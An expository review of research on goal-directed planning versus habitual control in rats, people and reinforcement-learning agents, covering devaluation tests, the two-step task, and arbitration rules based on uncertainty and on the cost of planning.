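# When Training Produces Goal-Directed Planning Rather Than Habitual Policies

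## Two ways to choose an action, and how to tell them apart

In goal-directed control, an agent chooses an action based on the outcome it expects and that outcome's current value. In habitual control, it chooses based on a stored response or a stored value, regardless of the outcome's current value. Psychologists drew this distinction to explain how rats behave in mazes and conditioning chambers. Computer scientists make a parallel distinction between programs that plan and programs that act on what they have already learned. The distinction also applies to artificial neural networks, because the people who build a network specify how to train it but usually not how the trained network will choose its actions.

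Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2018), illustrate the difference with the journey home from work. A commuter who has taken the same route for years can follow it with hardly a thought. But if they have promised to buy toilet paper and the usual route doesn't pass the shop, they need a mental map of the town and some effort to find one that does.

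Stimulus-response theorists, who dominated psychology in the first half of the twentieth century, held that learning only strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. Edward Tolman argued instead that a rat in a maze learns a "cognitive map" of the place and uses it to find its way. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) traces the history from this dispute to the two criteria that researchers now apply. Behaviour is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the animal wants that outcome when it chooses. A rat that presses a lever for food it no longer wants fails the second criterion, even if it knows what the lever does.

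### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from reward what to do, makes these ideas precise. A state is the situation the agent is in. In each state the agent can take certain actions, and each action causes a transition to another state, either with certainty or with some probability. Some states carry reward, and the amount can depend on the agent's needs. For example, water is worth more to a thirsty animal. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A stored policy is one that the agent has learned and applies without evaluating consequences at the moment of choice.

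Reward often comes several actions after the one that made it possible, so an agent needs some way of crediting early actions with what they eventually bring. The usual device is a value, written Q(s, a), for taking action a in state s. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), define it for tasks in which every trial finishes in some terminal state that either pays a reward or does not. Write R(s) for the probability that terminal state s pays, and T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Then:

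Q(s, a) = R(s), if s is terminal

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′), otherwise

The sum runs over every state s′ that might come next, and the maximum over every action a′ available in s′. An action's value is the average value of the states it may lead to, and a state's value is that of the best action available there. The definition is recursive, since each value depends on values one step later, until the chain reaches a terminal state. Here Q is the probability of eventually getting the reward if the agent chooses as well as possible after that action. More general versions add up rewards that arrive along the way and give later ones less weight.

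### Computing a value and recalling one

Daw and colleagues apply the definition to a standard conditioning experiment, in which a rat must press a lever and then enter a food magazine, the compartment that receives the pellet. The task has four states, and each trial begins in S0. Pressing the lever leads to S1, where a pellet is waiting in the magazine. Entering the magazine from S1 leads to S3, where the rat has its food and the reward is 1. Entering the magazine before pressing the lever, or pressing again when the pellet is there, leads to S2, where the reward is 0.

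Tree search computes the value of pressing the lever when the rat needs it. It requires a model of where each action leads and what each outcome is worth. The search starts at S0, where pressing the lever leads to S1. From S1, one action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to 0. The rat can choose the better one, so pressing the lever in S0 is worth 1. Entering the magazine straight away leads to S2 and is worth 0, so the rat should press the lever.

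This tree is tiny, but with two actions at every step, a ten-step sequence has 1,024 possible paths. A practical search has to cut off branches, or stop partway and use a stored estimate for the rest.

A cache replaces the tree with one number for each action in each state. In S0, it stores 1 for the lever and 0 for the magazine; in S1, it stores 0 for the lever and 1 for the magazine. The rat chooses by comparing two numbers, which takes very little computation but makes its behavior less flexible, because the 1 stored for the lever contains no record that the reward was a pellet or that the magazine comes next.

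The numbers come from trial and error. In temporal-difference learning, the best-known method, the agent compares the value it had stored for an action with what followed: any reward that arrived, plus the stored value of the next action. The difference is the prediction error, and the stored value moves a fraction α of the way towards closing it. In the simplest form of the rule that Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, set out:

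Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose that all the rat's values start at zero and α is one half. The first time the rat presses the lever and then enters the magazine, the value of pressing the lever stays at zero, because the next action still has a value of zero. The value of entering the magazine then rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the values rise to 0.25 for the lever and 0.75 for the magazine, and on the third they reach 0.5 and 0.875. The effect of the food on the values spreads backwards from the end of the sequence, only a little further on each trial.

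Model-based methods compute action values from a model of what leads to what, while model-free methods learn values, or the actions themselves, directly from reward. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that goal-directed control in animals is model-based tree search and that habitual control is model-free caching. Much of the later research starts from that pairing.

### The devaluation test

On a task the rat knows well, both methods lead it to press the lever, so watching it press doesn't show which one it used. The experimenter has to change something that would immediately affect a choice made by tree search but not one made from a cache. Outcome devaluation does this by changing how much the rat values the food.

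A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets worthless to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill of them or by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. The lever is out of reach during this stage, so the rat never presses it and gets a pellet it does not want. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever and counts how often the rat presses it.

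The reward in S3 has dropped from 1 to 0. A tree search run after the change finds no reward down either branch, so the lever's value is 0 at the first opportunity to press. The cached value is still 1, because the rat has neither pressed the lever nor entered the magazine since the pellets lost their value. A goal-directed rat should therefore press less from the start of the test, while a habitual rat should keep pressing as before.

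The inference depends on the lever delivering no food during the test. If pellets kept coming, a habitual rat would press, collect a pellet, find it worthless and register a negative prediction error. The stored value of entering the magazine would fall, and over later trials so would the value of pressing the lever. Both habitual and goal-directed rats would soon stop pressing, and the experimenter could not tell whether a given rat had foreseen the outcome or relearned its values.

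Withholding food during the test also reduces lever pressing, because any rat will eventually give up on a lever that produces nothing. The experimenter therefore compares rats whose pellets were devalued with rats whose pellets kept their value, or compares two actions of the same rat when only one leads to the devalued food. The difference in responding measures goal-directed control. Rats can prove goal-directed or habitual on this test, depending partly on how much training they have had.

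Devaluation tests the second criterion, whether the animal wants the outcome. Another procedure, contingency degradation, tests the first. The food keeps its value, but the experimenter makes it equally available whether or not the rat presses. A rat that acts on what its presses bring about now has no reason to press, and Dolan and Dayan again count a decline in pressing as the mark of goal-directed control.

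### The two-step task

Devaluation is a single test given after training. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task for people that makes a similar demand on every trial. The participant first chooses between two options. This choice leads to one of two second-stage states, each of which offers another choice between two options that may pay money. Each first-stage option is paired with a different second-stage state, which it leads to on 70% of trials (the common transition). It leads to the other state on 30% of trials (the rare transition).

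Those odds stay fixed for all 201 trials. Each of the four second-stage options has its own chance of a payout, which drifts at random between 25% and 75% so that the participant always has something new to learn. The experimenters explained this beforehand, and told participants that each first-stage option had a usual destination, but not which one.

In the original task, Tibetan characters labelled the first-stage options. A later version, described in Kool and colleagues' 2018 chapter, uses an easier story about space travel. Two spaceships fly to two planets, and each planet has two aliens who may give out treasure. Ship A usually flies to the red planet and ship B to the blue one. A participant takes ship A, lands on the blue planet instead, and gets treasure there. Which ship should the participant take next?

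After choosing ship A and receiving a reward, a model-free learner raises its value for ship A and becomes more likely to choose it again. A model-based learner raises its estimate for the blue planet, where it found the treasure, and so may come to prefer ship B, which goes there more often. Suppose it had estimated that the best alien on each planet pays out half the time, and the treasure raises its estimate for the blue planet to 0.6. Ship A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and ship B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

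The same reasoning, run through all four combinations of transition and payout, gives the standard predictions for the next first-stage choice:

| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | more likely to repeat | more likely to repeat |
| Common transition, no reward | more likely to switch | more likely to switch |
| Rare transition, reward | more likely to repeat | more likely to switch |
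| Rare transition, no reward | more likely to switch | more likely to repeat |

The two methods predict different choices only after rare transitions. Model-free choice shows a main effect of reward, while model-based choice shows an interaction between reward and transition. The second-stage choice can't distinguish them because there is no later stage to plan for, so both methods learn the same values there.

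A person may do some of each, so researchers usually fit a model in which the value of each first-stage option is a weighted average, w × (model-based value) + (1 − w) × (model-free value). They treat the fitted w as a measure of how much that person plans. This assumes that the interaction comes from planning, but some stored policies can also produce it.

### How an agent was trained and how it chooses

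For the rat with a cache, "model-free" describes both how it learned its values and how it now chooses. The two go together because the cache is a table, and a table can only be used to look things up. A neural network instead passes its input through many layers of computation, in some designs several times before each action, and training determines what that computation is. Whether the trained policy plans is therefore a separate question from whether the training algorithm used a model of the environment.

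Part of the confusion arises because "planning" can happen at two different times. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts a distinction based on when the agent uses its model. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model to improve its behaviour while it is interacting with the environment. The usual example is MuZero, which selects each action by running a tree search over a learned model of its environment. In background planning, the agent uses the model between interactions to improve its later behaviour.

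An agent that plans in the background can use a model during training and still act from stored values. Dyna, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, generates simulated experience from a model and trains a model-free learner on it. In their 2011 paper, Daw and colleagues consider a similar arrangement as a possible account of the brain, in which an actor selects actions and a critic supplies the errors that train the actor. If the critic's predictions came from a model, the actor would in effect learn the actions a planner would choose, and could later take them without planning.

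The opposite combination is also possible in principle. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that a sufficiently large and flexible network could learn its own planning procedure through purely model-free training. The training rule makes an action more likely if it was followed by more reward than the network had predicted, and less likely if it was followed by less. It doesn't restrict how the network chooses the action. If working through future moves internally leads to more reward than reacting to the current position, the rule can strengthen the connections that work through those moves, even though nobody gave the network a model or a search algorithm.

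Many definitions of planning require explicit deliberation with a model, which would seem to rule out such a network before anyone has examined it. Guez and colleagues consider a hypothetical network that has learned from examples to emulate a planner almost perfectly, and ask whether a definition should exclude it. They propose judging by behaviour. An agent that plans should cope with a vast range of new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to think.

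Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, look inside the agent instead. They say an agent plans if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition drops the requirement for an explicit model but still requires prediction, by whatever means the network achieves it.

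The internal criterion is more useful for predicting what a network will do when its goal changes. A near-perfect emulator might pass every behavioural test on the kind of problem it was trained on without forming any plans. If the old goal becomes worthless, a planner that has the new values will work out different moves, but an emulator that learned only from moves chosen for the old goal will keep producing those moves, much as the habitual rat keeps pressing its lever.

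## Arbitration by uncertainty

A rat with moderate training on a lever presses less once its food has lost its value, but a rat with extensive training keeps pressing. If rats have both a tree search and a cache, some process must determine which one controls a given press. Researchers call this process arbitration. In 2005, Daw and colleagues proposed that it depends on uncertainty, with each action's value coming from the method that estimates it with more certainty.

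### What the theory had to explain

Extensive training doesn't always make an action habitual. Rats that learn two actions for two foods, such as pressing a lever for one and pulling a chain for the other, still respond to devaluation after long training. Distance from the food also matters. When rats must press a lever and then enter the magazine, entering the magazine, the action closer to the food, stays sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. The evidence for this is weaker, because in the experiment that Daw and colleagues reproduce, the effect reached significance only when the control rats were pooled with two groups that had brain lesions, and few other studies report on overtrained magazine entry.

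Lesions can shift control in either direction. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, or with no dopamine supply to it, learn the task fairly normally but never form the habit. Even after overtraining, they press less for devalued food. Damage to the prelimbic cortex (part of the rat's prefrontal cortex), the dorsomedial striatum or the basolateral amygdala makes even moderately trained rats keep pressing for devalued food. Because animals can perform the task with either system impaired, Daw and colleagues modelled the two as separate learners working in parallel. Inactivating another prefrontal area, the infralimbic cortex, makes overtrained rats goal-directed again. Researchers don't usually count that area as part of the habit system, so it is a candidate site for the arbitration.

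### The variance rule

Ordinary reinforcement learning stores a single number for Q(s, a). Daw and colleagues used Bayesian versions of both methods, which keep a probability distribution over the possible values of Q(s, a), given the agent's experience. The tree system keeps a distribution over possible models of the task (its transition probabilities T and rewards R) and searches them to get a distribution over each Q. The cache stores a distribution for each action directly and adjusts it to agree with the distributions stored for the states that follow.

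A narrow distribution means that experience has pinned the value down, and a wide one means that many values are still plausible. The variance measures the width, and the rule picks the narrower distribution and uses its mean:

Q(s, a) = mean of Q_tree(s, a), if the variance of Q_tree(s, a) is smaller than that of Q_cache(s, a)

Q(s, a) = mean of Q_cache(s, a), otherwise

The agent then chooses among actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)), where a larger β makes it favour the action with the highest value more strongly. Because the arbitration rule applies separately to each action in each state, a rat can press the lever out of habit and then, on the same trial, enter the magazine because it wants the food.

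Uncertainty here means ignorance of an action's true value, which is different from risk. A lever that delivers a reward at random half the time is risky, but the value of pressing it is not uncertain if the rat has enough experience to know that the probability is one half.

Three assumptions determine how the variances change with training. One is that the tree uses experience more efficiently. In a cache, a pellet takes more than one trial to affect the value of the lever press, whereas in a tree it immediately changes the value of every action that can lead to it. The tree's estimates therefore have smaller variance early in training, even if both methods start out equally uncertain.

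Searching, however, introduces errors of its own, because a practical search skips some branches. Daw and colleagues model this inaccuracy as "computational noise", which adds to the variance at every step of the search. More training doesn't remove this noise, whereas recalling a stored value adds almost none.

The last assumption is that the task may change at any time. Old observations gradually become less relevant, so the amount of useful experience stops growing even if training continues, and neither variance falls to zero. This limit reduces the cache's precision more, because the cache needs more experience to reach the same precision.

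### A worked example

The following numbers are purely illustrative, and much simpler than the equations in the model. Let n be the number of past trials that still count as evidence about an action, and suppose that:

Tree variance = 0.05/n + 0.004 for each step of search

Cache variance = 0.2/n + 0.005

The cache's first term is four times as large because the cache uses experience less efficiently. Its constant, 0.005, represents the lasting error from relying on other stored values that may be out of date. At most 80 trials count, and if there are two levers, they split those trials equally. Evaluating a lever press takes two steps of search and a magazine entry takes one.

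| Action | n | Tree variance | Cache variance | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever press, one lever | 10 | 0.0130 | 0.0250 | tree |
| Lever press, one lever | 50 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 | equal |
| Lever press, one lever | 80 | 0.0086 | 0.0075 | cache |
| Magazine entry, one lever | 80 | 0.0046 | 0.0075 | tree |
| Lever press, two levers | 40 | 0.0093 | 0.0100 | tree |

With one lever, pressing becomes habitual after 50 trials. By then the cache has overcome most of its disadvantage in data, and the tree's two steps of noise are enough to make it less certain than the cache. Entering the magazine never becomes habitual, because one step of noise (0.004) is less than the cache's constant error. With two levers, each press is trained for at most 40 trials, fewer than the 50 needed, so neither becomes habitual.

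Daw and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated their full model, 250 times with one lever and 1,000 times with two actions for two foods. Early in training, the tree had the smaller variance for every action. With one lever, the cache later took control of the lever press, and devaluing the food no longer affected pressing. The tree kept control of magazine entry, and with two actions it also kept control of the presses.

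The simulations show that one rule can produce all the rat results. They are weaker evidence that the rule is correct, because the model reproduces the direction of each effect and was not meant to fit the rats' response rates. The shift to habit also depends entirely on computational noise in the tree search. Without that noise, the tree would have lower variance than the cache at every stage, and the rat would have no reason to use the cache. In the model, training improves the tree's knowledge of the task but not its search, whereas a neural network that learns to plan might also get better at searching.

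The theory treats habits as a sensible use of limited computation. For Daw and colleagues, the planner and the cache pursue the same reward, and the cache controls behavior when its estimate is likely to be more accurate. Some economists instead describe a rational planner in conflict with impulses.

### Further predictions

Unexpected changes in what leads to what should favour tree search, because they make relevant experience scarcer. In the worked example, more frequent changes might reduce the cap on relevant experience from 80 trials to 40, so even pressing a single lever would never become habitual.

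The structure of the task should matter too. In a fan-in structure, several states lead to the same next state. One visit to that shared state updates the tree's value for every route into it, while a cache has to correct each route separately, so fan-in should favour search. In a fan-out structure, one state can lead at random to any of several others. A tree has to learn about and evaluate each branch, while a cache needs only the average of what followed, so fan-out should favour caching.

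Incentive learning provides a sharper test. For some actions, devaluation reduces responding only if the animal has already experienced the food in its devalued state, for instance by eating it when full. The usual explanation is that the goal-directed system needs this experience to learn the food's new value. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that the experience reduces the tree's uncertainty, which allows it to take control from the cache. If they are right, devaluation should reduce responding in rats with lesions that disable the cache, even without the experience.

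### Reliability as a cheaper measure

Keeping full distributions over every value takes a lot of computation, and arbitration would be pointless if it took more computation than the planning it avoided. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, replaced variance with a running record of each system's recent prediction errors. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, explain that in this reliability model, the model-free system's record consists of the reward prediction errors from which it learns. The model-based system's record consists of state prediction errors, which are large when an action leads to an unexpected state.

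A system is more reliable when it makes fewer errors, and control shifts towards the more reliable system. The agent combines the two systems' values using a weight on model-based control. This weight resembles the w that researchers fit in the two-step task, except that it changes from trial to trial instead of staying fixed for each person.

When Lee and colleagues scanned people's brains, activity in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides tracked the reliability of the goal-directed and habitual systems. R&D World reported that the posterior putamen was active when, according to the model, the habitual system was computing values, and that its connection with the arbitrating prefrontal region changed depending on which system was more reliable.

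Reliability and variance can give different results. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and the agent has learned this exactly. The variance due to ignorance is then close to zero, but every trial still produces a sizeable state prediction error. The reliability model therefore treats the model-based system as unreliable when the environment is merely random, and so fails to distinguish uncertainty from risk.

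Kim and colleagues used such an environment in a two-stage task with 24 adults. In some blocks, each choice led to its usual destination 90% of the time, and in others the two possible destinations were equally likely. The second stage offered either two options or four. People tended to become more model-based with four options, although the researchers had expected the extra options to overwhelm planning and push people towards model-free choice. People fell back on model-free choice only when the transitions were also highly uncertain. The increase in planning agrees with the rat results for two actions, but the return to model-free choice suggests that the amount of computation matters as well as the reliability of the predictions.

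### Training length in people

The best-known claim in this literature is that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits. The evidence comes mainly from rats. In people, the main positive result is a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, in which participants pressed keys in a brain scanner to earn two snacks. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Participants with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those with three days kept pressing.

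de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failures to find such an effect. Two of the five experiments closely copied the 2009 procedure, apart from the scanner.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | How the outcome lost its value | Training compared | Bayes factor against a training effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | press a pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist | experimenters disconnected one electrode | 2 or 33 trials per stimulus | 1.8 |
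| 1B | 72 | press a pedal to avoid a noise in one ear | experimenters removed one earpiece | 4, 48 or 96 trials per stimulus | 0.7 |
| 2 | 43 | press keys to win coins | some coins now cost points | 32 or 160 trials per stimulus | 4.0 |
| 3A | 64 | press keys for M&Ms or Fritos | participants ate their fill of one snack | 1 day or 3 days | 4.0 |
| 3B | 51 | press keys for M&Ms or popcorn | participants ate their fill of one snack | 1 day or 3 days | 3.7 |

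The Bayes factor compares how well the data fit two models, one in which training length does not change the effect of devaluation and one in which it does. Values above 1 favour the first model. The two avoidance experiments provide almost no evidence either way, and the other three provide moderate evidence against an effect of training length.

People in all five experiments adjusted to the devaluation. In Experiment 1A, they cut their responses by 74% for the disconnected shock and by 2% for the one that still threatened them. Experiment 1B came closest to showing an effect of training, but the group with the most training was, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than the group with an intermediate amount, whereas a growing habit would have made it less sensitive. In Experiment 3A, the three-day group pressed an average of 8,642 times during training and the one-day group 1,897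 times, yet both responded to devaluation to the same degree.

These failures count less against the variance rule than against the general claim about practice. Every experiment taught people at least two responses for at least two outcomes, and rats trained that way also stay goal-directed. De Wit and colleagues raise this explanation for their first three experiments. In the two snack experiments, only one key worked at a time, but the periods for the two keys came in random order, unlike the uninterrupted training on one action that rats receive. The 2009 experiment had the same two-key design, so if this explanation is right, its positive result is more surprising than the failures.

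The original study also differed in ways that might have helped habits appear. It took place in a scanner, which is noisy and possibly stressful. Its three-day group also heard only on the first day that they needn't press for food they didn't want, whereas De Wit and colleagues reminded participants of this every day.

Devaluation might be the wrong test for people. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that used contingency degradation instead, with 50, 57 and 147 participants in the final samples. During training, pressing the right key brought coins with a probability of 0.6, and doing nothing brought none. In the test, the probability for pressing stayed the same, but doing nothing now paid with a probability of 0.9, so every press reduced the expected winnings.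 Over three days, people practised one key about four times as much as another.

In the first experiment, pressing fell from 0.90 to 0.38 presses per second for the overtrained key and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. The other two experiments also found no reliable effect of overtraining. An exploratory comparison in the first experiment, limited to each person's initial test, showed a nonsignificant trend toward more persistence on the overtrained key (p = .062). The researchers therefore made that comparison the main test of the largest experiment, where they found no significant difference (p = .38).

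Some participants kept pressing, but they tended to be the ones who still believed that pressing produced the coins. Their persistence was goal-directed action based on a false belief, but it would look like habit to anyone who recorded only the key presses.

### When devaluation is incomplete

In two later replications of the snack experiment, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues also found no effect of training length. But most participants in both training groups had hardly changed their pressing after devaluation, so both teams concluded that the task creates habits within a single day and that two more days of training add little.

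*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, that many of those people still wanted the food. They didn't have to eat it during the test, and they might have wanted it for later or thought that the point of the experiment was to collect more. To remove this ambiguity, the researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. After training, participants learned that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. Of the 107 people in the analysis, 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three.

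Training length again made no significant difference to the effect of devaluation. A cluster analysis, which sorted participants by how much their behaviour changed, grouped 71 as strongly responsive to devaluation and 36 as less responsive. The three-day group contained fewer of the less responsive participants (12 of 52) than the one-day group (24 of 55). If the task created habits within a day, the three-day group should have contained at least as many.

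The researchers also asked participants how pleasant they found each outcome. The larger the gap between their ratings of the still-valuable and devalued outcomes, the more they adjusted their pressing (a rank correlation of 0.32). In a reanalysis of the two snack studies, changes in how much people liked the foods gave similar correlations, of 0.20 and 0.28. Incomplete devaluation therefore explains some of the apparent habits, but correlations of this size leave most of the variation between people unexplained. Besides making the devaluation complete, the switch to money introduced an explicit rule, a written warning that gold now costs money, which may itself prompt people to think about what they are doing in a way that a full stomach does not.

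Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, taught participants when to respond and when to hold back, then changed which outcomes were valuable. Longer training made the responses feel more automatic but did not make participants less flexible. Participants made more errors when the new values conflicted with what they had learned, so the task revealed stored responses but did not show that extra practice strengthened them.

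Practice has clearer effects when people have to hurry. Molinero and colleagues cite an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people practised one set of responses extensively, then had to use another. They made more habitual errors when they had 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but not when they had longer. In a devaluation task by Luque and colleagues, people found it harder to switch away from a response after three days of training when they had at most half a second, but this difficulty disappeared when they had four seconds. Most tests of human habit give people plenty of time and ask them only to withhold a response, which may be the easiest way to control a habit.

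Practice can evidently store a response that people override when they have time to think. The variance rule compares only the likely accuracy of the two estimates. It has no term for the time or effort a search takes, so it can explain the effect of a deadline only if hurrying makes a search noisier.

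## Arbitration by the cost of planning

An animal collects no reward while it stops to plan. Rats often pause at a junction in a maze and turn their heads from one arm to the other before moving. Many researchers take this as a sign of planning, and rats do it much less after long training. The variance rule can't explain why the pauses fade, because its tree search runs on every trial, even when the cache ends up controlling the action. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) proposed that the agent decides beforehand whether to search, by comparing the likely gain from searching with the reward it would miss while searching.

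### The value of perfect information

As in the variance rule, the cache stores a probability distribution for the value of each action. Learning an action's true value helps only if it changes the choice. Either the action that looks best turns out to be worse than the runner-up, or some other action turns out to be better than the apparent best. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the stored mean values of the best and second-best actions. The gain from learning that action a is really worth x is then:

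Gain(a, x) = Q₂ − x, if a is the best action and x < Q₂

Gain(a, x) = x − Q₁, if a is any other action and x > Q₁

Gain(a, x) = 0, otherwise

Before searching, the agent doesn't know x. It therefore averages the gain over all the values the action might have, weighting each by its probability in the cache. The result is the value of perfect information, or VPI:

VPI(a) = Σ P(x) × Gain(a, x)

For a continuous distribution, an integral replaces the sum. By searching, the agent gives up R̄ × τ in reward, where τ is the search time and R̄ is the average reward the agent has recently earned per unit of time. The agent searches for the value of action a if VPI(a) > R̄ × τ, and otherwise uses the stored mean.

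This cost follows from discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. If each unit of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number just below 1, then the future rewards of an agent earning R̄ per unit of time are worth about R̄/(1 − γ). Delaying them all by τ loses roughly a fraction τ × (1 − γ) of that value, which is about R̄ × τ.

Suppose the best stored value is 5, and a rival action is equally likely to be worth 2 or 6. The rival's mean is 4, so without a search the agent would pass it over. A search that reveals the rival's value changes the agent's choice only if that value is 6, in which case the agent gains 1. The expected gain from searching is therefore 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If a search takes two seconds and the agent has been earning 0.2 per second, it forgoes 0.4 by searching, so planning is worthwhile. At 0.3 per second it would forgo 0.6, so it should act on its stored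 values.

Now suppose the rival is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. Its variance is the same as before, but both values are below 5, so the expected gain from planning is zero and the agent shouldn't plan if planning has any cost. The variance rule treats both cases alike because it compares the two systems' estimates of one action without considering the alternatives.

The rule assumes that a search reveals true values. Boedecker, Lampe and Riedmiller (2013), in *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards on the competition*, point out that "perfect information" is a slight misnomer, because a planner new to a task has a poor model of it. At that stage the cached values are very uncertain and the VPI is high, so the agent spends time on searches that can reveal little. Keramati and colleagues accept this flaw but expect it to be short-lived, because the planner learns from few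 observations and can often use what it sees or hears about a task before trying it.

### Habits, equal choices and response times

Keramati and colleagues simulated the lever-and-magazine task with 40 or 240 training trials before devaluation. Early in training, the stored value distributions for pressing the lever and entering the magazine overlapped widely, so the VPI exceeded the cost of planning and the agent planned. The distributions separated as the stored values came to favor pressing, and the agent stopped planning after roughly 100 trials. After devaluation, the agent trained for 40 trials immediately pressed less, while the agent trained for 240 trials kept pressing as before.

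On this account, the overtrained rat keeps pressing because devaluation does not change the cached values, and so does not change the estimated benefit of searching. The simulated habit eventually breaks down during the test. No food arrives, so R̄ falls towards zero and time spent planning forfeits little reward. The stored values of the two actions also move closer together, and the VPI rises. The agent then starts to plan again.

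Two levers that earn equally valuable foods give a different result. However long the training, their distributions go on overlapping, since the cache never becomes certain. The VPI stays above the cost, and the agent remains goal-directed. This matches an experiment in which rats could choose between a lever for pellets and a lever for sucrose solution, and still responded to devaluation after extensive training. The variance rule gives the same answer because two levers divide the experience between them. The explanations come apart when the outcomes are identical or differ clearly in value, as Keramati and colleagues' predictions for extensively trained animals show:

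| Available actions | Variance rule | VPI rule |
|---|---|---|
| One rewarded action | habitual | habitual |
| Two, with the same outcome | either, depending on the parameters | goal-directed |
| Two, with different outcomes of equal value | goal-directed | goal-directed |
| Two, with outcomes of clearly different value | goal-directed | habitual |

In 2011 they knew of no experiment that had tested the second or fourth case with both actions available at once. The evidence on magazine entry seems to count against their rule. Once the pellet is waiting, entering the magazine is clearly better than pressing the lever again, so by their rule magazine entry should become habitual at least as early as lever pressing. The rat data, though thin, suggest that it stays goal-directed.

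Response times support the VPI rule. In one experiment, people learned when to touch a screen and when to hold back, and the experimenters then reversed the correct responses without warning. Reaction times fell as people learned, rose after the reversal and fell again, and the simulated planning time followed the same pattern. People also respond more slowly when they have more options, but only until they are well practised. The model reproduces both effects, but its planning time grows linearly with the number of options, whereas human reaction time grows logarithmically. A single habit system that responded more slowly when options had similar values could also produce some of these delays, but it couldn't explain why people who have just received instructions choose correctly from the first trials.

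### When planning pays

If people weigh the gains from planning against its costs, they should plan more when planning brings more reward. The two-step task can distinguish model-based from model-free choice, but it is poorly suited to testing this prediction because planning hardly affects reward. In 2016, Kool and colleagues simulated agents with many different learning rates and degrees of randomness, and found that the agents earned about the same reward as w, the weight on model-based values, varied from 0 to 1.

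Five features of the task limit the benefit of planning. The chances of a payout stay within a narrow range, so two options differ by only about 17 percentage points on average. These chances also drift slowly, so cached values have time to adjust. Rare transitions sometimes send a participant who has planned well to the wrong planet. Each planet has two aliens, so both planets are likely to offer a reasonable option, and the choice of spaceship matters less. A single win or loss is also weak evidence of an alien's current chance of paying out, so the planner works from poor estimates.

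Changing any one of these features did little to strengthen the relation between planning and reward, but changing all five made it about 230 times as strong. The multiple is so large partly because the relation started close to zero.

In the redesigned task, each trial begins with one of two pairs of spaceships. One ship in each pair always flies to the red planet and the other always flies to the purple one. Each planet has a single alien that gives or takes away points, and the amount changes quickly over the session. If the red planet has just given many points, a planner will choose the ship that goes there, whichever pair appears next. A model-free learner raises the value only of the ship it took, so it has to learn about the other pair separately.

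Kool and colleagues then gave people recruited online one of the two tasks each. The fitted w did not predict reward among the 197 people in the original task (r = 0.10, p = .15), but it did among the 184 in the redesigned task (r = 0.55). According to the fitted regressions, moving from purely model-free to purely model-based choice would add 0.51 points per trial in the redesigned task and 0.01 in the original. A correlation between people can't show that planning itself earned the points, since attentive people might both plan more and choose better. But the simulations gave the same result when only w varied between the agents being compared.

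People also planned more when planning earned more reward. The median w was 0.48 in the redesigned task and 0.27 in the original. They may have noticed that planning was worthwhile, but the redesigned task also had predictable transitions, and people could lose points in it. Either difference could have prompted them to think harder, whether or not it helped.

Planning brings no extra reward in the original task, which may also explain why earlier work found that stress and competing mental tasks make people less model-based on it, while almost nothing makes them more so. If planning doesn't increase their reward, people have no reason to do more of it and good reason to give it up when it becomes harder.

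### Raising the stakes

Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, varied the reward within each task to separate the benefit of planning from the task's other features. A cue at the start of each trial showed whether rewards would be worth their normal value or five times that. High stakes should increase planning in both tasks if large rewards simply make people concentrate, but only in the redesigned task if people weigh the benefit of planning against the effort it takes.

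The second prediction held. For the 98 people in the redesigned task, the median w was 0.65 at low stakes and 0.87 at high stakes, a modest but reliable increase (p = .002). For the 100 people in the original task, the medians were 0.17 and 0.31, but the change was not consistent from person to person (p = .63). The two effects differed significantly (p = .014). In both tasks, people chose the option they valued more highly more consistently when the stakes were high, so inattention doesn't explain the null result in the original task.

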